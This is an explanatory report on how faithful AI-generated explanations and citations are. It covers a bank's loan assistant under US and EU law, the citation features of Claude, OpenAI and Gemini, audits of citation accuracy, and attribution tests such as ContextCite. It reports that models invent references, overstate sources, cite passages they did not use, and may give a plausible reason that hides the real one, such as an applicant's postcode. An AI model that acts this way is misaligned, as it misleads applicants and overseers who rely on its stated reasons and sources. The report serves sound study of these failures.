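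The lawyer is right about how much detail the law requires, but the explanation must also be true. The Court wrote of principles "actually applied", and the CFPB's interpretation refers to factors "actually considered or scored". If the assistant refused because of the postcode, a letter that gives debts as the reason is inaccurate, however short it is. A model's fluent reason, like a familiar reason ticked on the sample form, can be chosen because it sounds right. Article 86 has no equivalent of "actually", but an explanation of the wrong elements could hardly be meaningful.

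Being in the assistant's context is not enough to make the debts the reason for its decision, though the lawyer might argue that the assistant therefore "considered" them. The applicant's job, postcode and repayment history were in the context too. If that were enough, the bank could pick any unfavourable line in the file and call it the reason.

The bank may therefore send the model's sentence if it has evidence for it beyond the fact that the model wrote it. Written reasons can omit the deciding factor, as in the loan case where that factor was the applicant's religion. For each refusal, the bank could lower the applicant's debts in the input and run the assistant several times, since its output varies by chance, to see whether the recommendation changes. It would also have to vary other details, or it might miss a second cause.

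The bank also has simpler options. Ordinary software could compare the debt payments with the 40% limit and refuse automatically, which would make the stated reason true by design. Or an officer could check the figure against clause 4.2 and refuse on that ground. The bank would then be reporting the officer's reason, so it would matter less whether the assistant's reason was faithful. This only works if the officer really makes the decision, and an officer who sees a recommendation with a persuasive reason may simply approve it.

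Citing clause 4.2 creates a further problem in Europe. Suppose the assistant relies on parametric memory to refuse heavily indebted applicants, and would refuse them whatever limit the policy set. An American letter that named only the debts would be accurate, because the debts were a factor. The GDPR requires the bank to explain the principles it applied as well as the data, and citing the 40% limit would misstate those principles. It would also mislead applicants, because the assistant might still refuse someone who then reduced their debts to 39%.

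### When lower debts would not have changed the decision

Suppose the bank lowers the debt payments to 30% of income in a copy of the file, and the assistant still recommends refusal. The letter could still be true if the file also shows missed payments that rule out a loan under clause 4.5, since both grounds may have been real. The bank can test this by removing the missed payments from the copy and then varying the debts. If the recommendation changes with the debts, they were a real ground for refusal.

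The letter would still be incomplete. An American lender must disclose the principal reasons, and here there are two, which is within the four that the CFPB considers useful. In Europe, the bank could name the debts as one ground, but it could not truthfully say that lower debts would have led to approval. It would have to say that both the debts and the missed payments prevented approval.

If a refusal letter cites debts and missed payments, but the assistant still refuses after the bank corrects both and approves only when the postcode changes, the letter omits the factor that mattered. Now that the effects test has been abolished, a lender's treatment of postcodes may no longer violate Regulation B merely because it harms one racial group more than others. But if the postcode was a principal reason for the refusal, American law still requires the lender to say so in the letter.

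The applicant probably wouldn't learn any of this from the letter. In Europe, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from the bank, which could include logs and the results of such tests. An American applicant can sue, but would first have to suspect that the postcode affected the decision.

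## How do built-in citations work?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell citations as a feature of their models, so the bank's engineers don't have to build the link to clause 4.2 themselves. Once they switch the feature on, answers include links to passages or web pages. A language model does part of the work of citing and ordinary software does the rest, and how far a reader can rely on a citation depends on which parts each one did.

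### Claude's citations

Developers who wanted sources used to prompt the model to quote them. But a model that copies a passage token by token can change a word or invent the whole quotation. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, points to a remedy that Matt Yeung described in 2024 as "deterministic quoting", which guarantees that quotations are copied from the document. Anthropic built a feature of this kind into Claude in January 2025.

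Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, describes the process. Software splits each document into sentences and puts them in the model's context along with the question. The model writes its answer with citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each citation into the text of the cited sentences and their location in the document. Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as model output, because the model doesn't write it.

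In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks what colour each of them is. The answer comes back in pieces, some with a citation attached:

| Piece of the answer | Quoted text | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the document, | None | | |
| the grass is green | "The grass is green. " | 0 | 20 |
| and | None | | |
| the sky is blue | "The sky is blue." | 20 | 36 |

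Character positions start at 0, and the end position is that of the first character after the quotation. The first sentence has 19 characters and a space after it, so its quotation runs from 0 to 20. The second has 16 characters and runs from 20 to 36.

This design guarantees that the cited passage exists and that the quotation matches it. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* described citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. Anthropic has since dropped that sentence, but *Citations* still describes the same mechanism.

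The design doesn't guarantee that the cited passage supports the claim. If Claude had written "the sky is green" and cited the second sentence, the software would have attached "The sky is blue." with the correct location, because none of the documented steps compares the claim with the quotation. Anyone would notice that mismatch, but a loan officer might miss one when the quotation is a long clause about debt ratios.

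The feature also doesn't measure whether the passage caused the claim. Claude could have answered that grass is green from what it learned in training, and the citation would look the same. To find out, a developer would have to run a separate test, such as changing the document to "The grass is purple" and checking whether Claude's answer changes.

### What an exact quotation can leave out

An exact quotation can still leave out context that readers need. Willison tried the feature on an essay about language models in 2024. Claude wrote that "the GPT-4 barrier was completely broken" and cited a passage that begins with the writer's relief that "this has changed completely". Readers have to go back to the sentence before the quotation to find out what "this" was.

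Developers can also make quotations too long to be useful. Claude normally cites whole sentences, but if a developer supplies larger blocks, it cites whole blocks. In an example from Anthropic's *Search results*, a statement about access keys comes with a quotation that also covers how many requests each customer may send. If the bank loaded its lending policy as a single block, every citation would return the entire policy.

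With PDFs, the quotation matches the text that software extracted from the file, which may differ slightly from the printed page. Anthropic's coding guide *Citations* (2024, since updated) shows Claude answering a question about a research paper. The extraction lost the hyphen where the paper splits a hyphenated word across two lines, so the displayed quotations contain "selfimprovement" and "nonevasive". The citation locates the quotation only by page number, and Claude can't cite a scanned page that has no extractable text.

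Claude decides whether to cite each statement, and Anthropic warns that answers may contain few or no citations if the developer asks only for structured data. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic also warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might cite less than other models unless users told it to cite. In the coding guide, a pet shop's customer asks why there is no tracking number yet. Claude cites two sentences from the shop's help pages, then adds without a citation that the order probably hasn't shipped. This inference is sensible, but the part that answers the customer's question has no citation. In other answers, an uncited sentence might come from memory or from a passage that Claude failed to cite.

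Developers can give each document a title and background notes, which Claude reads but can't cite. If the bank's notes on an application mentioned that the applicant lives in a poor district, this could influence Claude's recommendation, but the citations would still point only to the file and the policy.

### "Uses to generate responses"

At launch, Anthropic (2025) advertised the feature as providing references to "the exact sentences and passages" that Claude "uses to generate responses". This means the cited text helped shape the response, which the mechanism doesn't establish. Claude identifies the sentences as it writes, and software fetches them. Neither step tests whether the answer would have been different without those sentences.

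The claim is still often true. A model is very unlikely to have learned the terms of a private contract in training, so if it states them correctly, it almost certainly got them from the contract. But the wording also covers citations for facts the model had already learned in training. Anthropic's current documentation instead refers to passages that "support each claim", which is closer to what a reader can check.

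In internal evaluations, Anthropic found that built-in citations did better than most systems developers had made themselves, raising "recall accuracy by up to 15%". That figure is the best result, not a typical one. Recall normally means the share of the passages a model should cite that it does cite. It doesn't measure precision, which is the share of the model's citations that are good. Anthropic reports in the coding guide that precision also improved, but gives no figure there.

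Tarun Amasa, chief executive of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0% and that references per response rose by 20%. The first figure combines invented sources with badly formatted ones, so it's unclear how common each was. A rate near zero is expected, because software that copies only from supplied documents can't return an invented passage. The figure doesn't count real passages cited for claims they don't support. The increase in references also gives readers more to check.

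Thomson Reuters endorsed the feature more modestly. Jake Heller, who runs its legal assistant CoCounsel, said the company had first made its own citations, which were hard to build and maintain. This is good evidence that the feature saves engineers work.

### Links to web pages

When a model searches the web, nobody has chosen the documents in advance. OpenAI's web search lets the model decide whether to search. It can run a search, and OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page or look for words within it. The response includes a record of these actions, usually with the search queries.

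For each link in the answer, OpenAI returns the page's address, its title and a position in the answer. It doesn't return a passage from the page, so a reader has to open the page and look for the evidence. According to OpenAI's technical reference, the position marks where the citation appears in the message, so the reader must also judge how much of the preceding text the link is meant to cover.

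Developers can also request the full list of URLs that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations. An auditor can search the full list for pages that contradict the answer. But a page on the list may have had no effect on the answer.

In a guide for developers who supply their own sources, OpenAI explains how its models write citations. Each source gets a label, such as "block5". The model cites a source by writing its label between special characters, and software replaces this whole marker with a link. OpenAI recommends markers close to those it used in training, because unfamiliar formats lead to more mistakes. It also suggests telling the model never to invent a label. The model may still invent one, so the developer's software has to check each label against the list of sources. OpenAI's own search seems to use similar markers. In the forum thread *Unexpected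 citation markers appearing in text output when using File Search*, a developer reports that raw markers appear in answers when web search is combined with a strict output format.

Gemini, Google's model, also decides whether to search. In Google's example, a user asks who won Euro 2024, and the model runs one search, for "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The response links the first sentence of the answer (characters 0 to 56), which reports Spain's 2–1 win over England, to a page on aljazeera.com, and the second and last sentence, which calls this Spain's record fourth title, to a page on uefa.com. The second span begins at 57 and should end at 126, but the example gives 124, which would cut off the last two characters.

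These spans show more clearly than OpenAI's positions which statement each link belongs to. But the response contains no passage from either page. Google says the model handles the search and the citations "automatically", which doesn't explain how it matches a sentence with a page.

Older guides to Gemini show a different citation format. Google changed it with the Interactions API, a new interface for calling its models that entered testing in December 2025 and is now the default, as The Decoder's *Google makes Interactions API the default interface for Gemini models and agents* reported. The older interface still works. Its responses contain a list of sources and a separate list that connects parts of the answer to them, according to Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*.

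That format used to give each link a confidence score, from 0 to 1, for how likely the source was to support the claim. Google provided these scores up to Gemini 2.0, but for Gemini 2.5 and later models the list of scores is empty, and Google tells developers to ignore it. In the newer format, a web citation includes an address, a title and the span of text "attributed to this source", but no confidence score, according to Google Cloud's *Annotation*.

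Claude's web search returns a quotation with each link, but cuts it off at 150 characters. In the example in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the answer gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's birth date and birthplace, but the quotation from Wikipedia includes the date and breaks off before any birthplace. The rest of the article may well support the birthplace, but the reader can't tell from the quotation. The developer can't look up what the model read either, because Anthropic encrypts the content of the search results it returns.

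A link to a web page guarantees less than a citation to a supplied document. The vendors say the links come from search results, so the page should exist, but its owner may change it later. The reader has to check whether it supports the claim. As with document citations, none of these products measures whether the page caused the claim, even though OpenAI's reference defines a web citation as a resource "used to generate a model response".

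### Checking an answer after it is written

Google Cloud also sells a service that looks for sources to support text written elsewhere. According to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, a developer submits the text with up to 200 reference passages, which Google calls facts. The service treats each sentence as one claim and looks for facts from which the whole claim follows. It skips sentences such as "Here is what I found", which don't need a source.

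The service returns citations for the claims it classifies as supported, and a support score from 0 to 1 for the whole text. The score is roughly the share of claims that the facts support. The developer can also set a citation threshold between 0 and 1, which is 0.6 by default. Raising it produces fewer but stronger citations. Google says a check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can check every answer before showing it.

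Google's examples use two descriptions of the film *Titanic* as facts. One covers its director, stars, release date and awards, and the other covers the story of the ship. Three of the sample answers begin with the correct statement that James Cameron directed the film, and differ in what comes next:

| Second claim | Support score | Source cited for the second claim |
|---|---|---|
| The film came out in 1997 | 0.99 | Description of the ship's story |
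| It was based on a sinking that killed 1,500 people | 0.95 | Description of the ship's story |
| It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet | 0.54 | None |

One of the last answer's two claims is supported, and its score is close to a half. Kate Winslet did star in the film, but the service checks the whole sentence at once, so the mistake about Brad Pitt leaves it without a citation. A chatbot could withhold this answer because of its low score.

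The first row cites the wrong passage. The service was right that the facts support 1997, but the date is in the description of the director and cast, and the cited passage doesn't mention it. This may be a mistake in Google's documentation and not something the service would do. Still, a developer who saw a score of 0.99 would have little reason to check the citation.

This service estimates whether a passage supports a claim, which Claude's citations don't check. The estimate can be wrong, and it covers only agreement with the supplied facts, which may be false. Its quotations are also less reliable than those in Claude's citations. In Google's examples, the cited version of the ship's story leaves out a few of the original words, including "ship of dreams", without marking the omission.

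The bank could use both products. Suppose its assistant writes, "Debt payments take up 46% of the applicant's income. Clause 4.2 sets a limit of 40%." Claude's citations would show the officer the exact words from the file and the policy. If the bank then sent the two sentences to Google's service, with the file and the policy as facts, both should pass. If the assistant had given the limit as 45%, the second sentence should lose its citation.

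But the service checks only what the sentences state, so both correct ones would still pass if the assistant had refused the loan because of the postcode.

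## How often do cited sources support the claims?

Researchers have run checks like those of Google's grounding service on large numbers of citations that chatbots and research tools chose themselves, and have repeatedly found four kinds of failure. Some cited sources never existed, and others once existed but now have dead links. Some pages cover the right topic but don't support the claim. Others support the claim but are poor sources, such as a lender's advertisement cited for how much debt is safe.

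In a well-known early audit in 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four search engines that answer in prose with links. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 51.5% of the sentences in that audit were fully supported by their citations, while 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they came with. Some later audits count sentences, while others count citations or whole answers, so their percentages can't be compared directly.

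### References that don't exist

When a model writes a reference from memory, it can give a plausible title, journal and list of authors for a paper that doesn't exist. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in 40 fields of computer science. They searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. They found no close match for half of the roughly 332,000 references, and counted these as invented. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek's model, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5, 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

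The models did best with famous papers, which came up repeatedly, and worst with recent ones. Xu and colleagues could not trace 28% of the references dated 2000 and 99% of those dated 2025, a year that the models' training data barely covered.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the prompt required 10, 20 or 30 references at a time whether or not the model could supply that many real ones. They also don't measure memory alone, because some runs allowed online search. Search had no consistent effect, which is odd, since a model that looked up every paper should rarely invent one. The models may not have searched for each reference.

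Some published papers contain invented references. Xu and colleagues also checked 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of papers had at least one reference that was untraceable or seriously wrong, rising to 1.61% in 2025. The increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools, although people made such mistakes before.

The best-known legal example of invented citations is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT made up (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*). This single case doesn't show how often legal research tools invent sources.

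Newer models that search before they cite seem to invent far fewer sources. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had five tools look for papers that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in July and August 2026. Every paper they named was real, though two of the search reports got some titles wrong. A sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, listed a paper that doesn't exist, but the researchers didn't score that search because it had used their own published dataset.

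Small errors in real references are harder to notice. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 papers and asked for the full references three times. With web search alone, 6.7% of the references contained false details. For instance, the model changed the unfamiliar name Ma'mon Abu Hammad to Manal Abu Hammad and made up page numbers it couldn't find. When software copied the records directly from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, there were no false details. Claude's citation feature avoids misquotation in the same way.

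Models can also make mistakes when asked to repair a bad reference. *CiteAnchor* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with web search on faulty references, some of which matched no recoverable source. For those, the model should have flagged the reference without suggesting a replacement, but it did so only 31% of the time. Otherwise, it missed the fault or offered a source anyway. A system built for the task, running on the same model, got 92% right.

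### Dead links

When a link doesn't open, a reader can't tell whether the page has gone or never existed. Rao and colleagues looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once been real. If it had none, they classified the address as invented. Their results for four tools from 2024 and 2025 show how much the mix varies:

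| Tool | Links that failed | Archived copy exists | No archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Most of the failed links from OpenAI's deep research tool led to pages that had once existed, which suggests that it found them through an outdated search index. None of GPT-4o's failed links had an archived copy, so the model may have written those addresses without taking them from search results. Rao and colleagues describe their counts of invented addresses as a lower bound, but the true figures could also be lower, because a real page that the archive missed would count as invented.

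Dead links are an old problem. A 2014 study by Klein and colleagues, cited in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), found that a substantial share of web references in scholarly articles had already decayed. Dead links are also the easiest of the four failures to fix, because ordinary software can test a link. When Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool to check its links and let it replace the bad ones, the share that failed fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had just rejected.

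### Real pages that don't back the claim

A working link can lead to a page that is on topic but doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in deep research, where a model runs many searches and writes a long report with links. They gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions. Software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their links, fetched the pages and tested whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the claim.

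| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
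| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. But for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the cited sources supported between 39% and 77% of claims, depending on the model. The contrast was sharpest for GPT-5.4, where nearly every link opened and 94% of the pages were on topic, but fewer than half supported the claim. The other three models, whose weights anyone can download, often failed to produce a report with citations. Pixtral Large produced one for only 17% of the questions.

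Several choices in the method probably lower the support figures. The judge scored uncertain cases as failures, so the failures include claims that the page may well support. A link at the end of a passage counted for every uncited sentence before it, including any remark or inference the link wasn't meant to support. In the topic test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, less than a thousand words of English. Onweller and colleagues don't mention such a limit for the support test, but if there was one, any claim that rested on a later part of a long page would have failed.

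The paper doesn't name the judge model. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The table may also rest on about 30 questions per model instead of 130, because every model's rate of producing a usable report is a multiple of 1/30, such as 83.3% or 96.7%, and those percentages aren't possible with 130 questions.

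All the authors work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which advises companies on AI and so has some interest in showing that AI needs checking. A PwC team that included several of them has since published evidence against this kind of test. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a long report on 25 topics and had eight models judge its 624 citations. The models caught at least 86% of even the subtlest planted errors, but they also rejected 18% to 47% of the citations that did support their claims, according to labels that a person had reviewed.

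If the earlier judge wrongly rejected 30% of good citations and accepted no bad ones, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 68% instead of 48%, which would still leave about a third of the claims without support. This is only an illustration, because the rejection rates come from about 115 good citations in a single document.

A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that many claims were supported by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims were nearly as accurate as properly cited ones. Claims that matched no page were less accurate.

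### When a model searches more

People tend to assume that a report based on more searching is more reliable. Onweller and colleagues tested this by limiting how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make. The share of claims with support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
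| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so the models did not start citing irrelevant pages. Onweller and colleagues think the models had too much material to keep track of and attributed facts to the wrong sources.

A strict judge can't easily explain the decline, since it would have been equally strict at every search depth. But a longer search may also change what the model writes. A report built on 150 calls may contain more sentences that combine information from several pages and that no single page fully supports, or more uncited sentences before each link. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

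The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The paper doesn't report how many citations it counted at each depth, and the samples may be small, since 11 good citations out of 14 would give 78.6%. Most of GPT-5.4's fall happens between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150, with a drop of only nine points between 10 and 100. Claude's decline is smaller and steadier. Two models are also too few to show that every research tool gets worse with depth.

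### Medicine and news

SourceCheckup, an automated audit by Wu and colleagues (2025), tested whether the sources cited in medical answers support their claims. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues, it covered seven models and found that 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support.

Those two results are more consistent than they look. If each statement independently has a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with five statements has only a 17% chance of being fully supported. A patient who acts on the whole answer is therefore more likely to encounter an unsupported statement than one who reads a single sentence.

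In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. EBU and BBC report that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, most often with sources. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% had serious sourcing problems, including missing or wrong attributions. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

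The BBC found that 37% of the assistants' answers about its own news had significant problems, down from 51% in its first study, earlier in 2025. Companies update these products often, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how the same assistants handle news at the end of 2026.

### Accurate citations of poor sources

A claim can match its source exactly and still mislead, if the source is a shop's blog and the question is about medication. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, scored this problem separately from support. They took 11,200 real questions from 28 communities on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, covering subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance, and put them to ten models from five companies. They then judged 761,495 citations in three ways:

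- Accuracy: does the sentence reflect what the page says? 30.6% of citations failed.
- Type of source: is this kind of publication credible enough for the subject? 27.1% failed.
- Purpose: does the page's aim suit the question? 5.1% failed, for example because a factual question got a promotional page.

The judge was a small model, GPT-4o mini, but it was better validated than the judge in *Cited but Not Verified*. Seo and colleagues compared its judgments with those of three people on 200 examples of each task and found strong agreement.

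There was a trade-off between citing sources accurately and choosing suitable ones. Only 8% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42% misreported the source. Only 12% of Claude Haiku's citations did so, but 30% were to unsuitable sources. As answers cited more sources, the share of inaccurate citations fell from 35% to 28%, while the share of unsuitable sources rose from 22% to 31%. This complicates Onweller and colleagues' conclusion that models citing more were less accurate. They compared different companies' models on long reports, so something other than the number of citations may explain their pattern.

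The purpose of a question affected accuracy much less than the choice of model. Overall, 0.42% of citations failed on accuracy, type and purpose all at once, as would be expected by chance if the three kinds of failure were unrelated. So checking only whether sources support the claims would miss most of the unsuitable ones. The share of unsuitable sources nearly doubled for questions about health, money and similar subjects, where the risk matters most.

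The scoring of source types is crude because it uses a fixed grid of subjects and kinds of publication. Panels of specialists checked the grid, but it still counts a cancer specialist's blog as a bad medical source and an outdated government page as a good one. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists what a fuller check of a health source would cover, including the study's design, its date and the people it studied. The true share of unsuitable sources may also be higher than 27%, because Seo and colleagues could fetch only 58% of the web addresses and most of the failures were forums.

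The paper attributes most of the variation to the companies' search systems, since models from the same company had similar profiles. But those models usually share training methods as well as a search engine, so either could explain the similarity. The paper's headline claim is that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation (the introduction gives 90%). That figure is high mostly because each answer had about 11 citations, any of which could be misleading.

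Zhen and colleagues report that Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) found that about 16% of the sources cited by four search engines were written by AI. Such a source can support a claim word for word while repeating another model's mistake. Sources written by people can also be wrong. One of the literature reviews that Al Kalbani and colleagues had AI tools write described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer of air. Several of the papers do describe it that way, but by the original definition it is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

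### The models of late 2026

None of these audits covers GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. The most recent evidence is on GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, whose citation errors have shifted from inventing sources towards overstating what sources say.

In the Spanish plume study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each recorded how 102 papers used the term, with a quotation from almost every paper. All 201 quotations were exact. But 84 of the papers mentioned the plume only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified 79% of those as substantial discussions, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 5. A reader who checked the quotations would find no errors but would still overestimate how much scientists had written about the subject.

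Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for the same fault in the conclusions of long reports. A model might write that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem when its sources show only that the technique reduces it. Checking a single citation can miss this, because some of the evidence supports the claim. So for each conclusion, one model searched all the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence against it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no overstatement) to 5.

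Singha Roy and colleagues consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On one set of research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These percentages may be somewhat high, because a person who rescored a sample agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

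Part of the cause is that the models rarely open the pages they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise relied on search snippets, typically of about 600 characters, which are rarely long enough to include a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone reduced it much less. A research tool might therefore avoid some of the decline that Onweller and colleagues measured if it used its extra tool calls to open pages it had already found instead of looking for more, but nobody in these studies tested this.

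## Did the model use the source it cites?

Audits of support compare a claim with the page it cites, so they can't show whether the page affected what the model wrote. To test this, researchers change the model's context or activations and measure how much the answer or citation changes. Their estimates of how often models cite sources they didn't use range from about 1% to 57%, largely because researchers count different things.

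### Removing passages

The simplest measure of influence is leave-one-out. Software keeps the answer fixed, removes one passage from the context and computes how much less probable the same answer becomes. For a passage $s$, the score is

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus s, Q)$$

where $R$ is the answer, $Q$ the question, $C$ the context and $C \setminus s$ the context without the passage. A score near zero means that removing the passage made little difference. The formula uses logarithms because the probability of a whole answer is a product of many token probabilities and can be extremely small.

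Leave-one-out breaks down when two passages state the same fact. Suppose the bank's assistant writes "The policy limits debt payments to 40% of income", and the context gives that limit both in clause 4.2 and on a summary page. The probability of the sentence might vary like this:

| Passages in the context | Probability $p$ | Log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clause and summary | 95% | 2.94 |
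| Clause only | 94% | 2.75 |
| Summary only | 94% | 2.75 |
| Neither | 10% | −2.20 |

Removing only the clause or only the summary gives a score of log 0.95 − log 0.94, or about 0.01. Leave-one-out therefore assigns almost no importance to either passage. But removing both gives a score of 2.25, so together they account for most of the assistant's confidence.

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, reduces this problem by removing passages in random combinations:

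1. Software splits the context into sentences or passages and draws a random mask, a list of ones and zeros that keeps each piece with a probability of one half.
2. It runs the model on the pieces that remain and records the probability of the original answer.
3. It converts that probability to log-odds, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1, while the output of a linear formula can.
4. It repeats these steps with new masks, typically 32 times in all.
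5. It looks for weights that predict the log-odds from the masks.

In the last step, the software chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(g(v_i) - w \cdot v_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $v_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ masks and $g(v_i)$ is the log-odds of the answer under that mask. The first part is the error of the prediction. The second is a penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, that pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. Statisticians call this a LASSO fit. The penalty suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also keeps the cost down, since the number of runs required depends mainly on how many sentences matter and grows only slowly with the length of the context.

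In the bank's example, removing the clause lowers the log-odds by 0.19 when the summary is present and by 4.95 when the summary is absent. Random masks produce both situations equally often, so without the penalty each passage gets the average, 2.57. Both passages now receive credit, but the fit is rough, predicting a probability of 27% when both are missing, while the true figure is 10%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear formula may fail when many sources repeat the same information. If ten passages gave the limit, a random mask would remove all ten about once in 1,024 tries, so 32 runs would almost never show what the assistant does without any of them. A user can test for this by leaving a few runs out when fitting the weights, then checking whether the weights predict those runs.

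The method can also miss indirect influence. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the age follows from the model's previous sentence, so removing the source of the birth year may barely affect the stated age. A passage that supports an answer also gets a low score if the model learned the fact in training and didn't rely on the passage. That score is correct for a test of faithfulness, which should measure whether the model used the passage, though some users may find it odd.

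In tests on two small models, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the answer's probability at least as much as removing those chosen by methods that use less compute. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the context as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Its main drawback is that each explanation requires 32 extra runs, which take about 32 times as much compute as the answer.

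### Planting the model's own words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a model cites a passage because it used it, adding a few irrelevant words to another passage shouldn't change the citation. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, along with five Wikipedia passages for each. Then they added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and asked again.

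When the researchers planted the phrase in a random passage, the model cited that passage for it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had considered relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages that it had already cited for something else. The paper's summary presents the 57% as the share of citations that are post-rationalised, but the researchers had altered the contexts to provoke the fault, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use.

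*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context.

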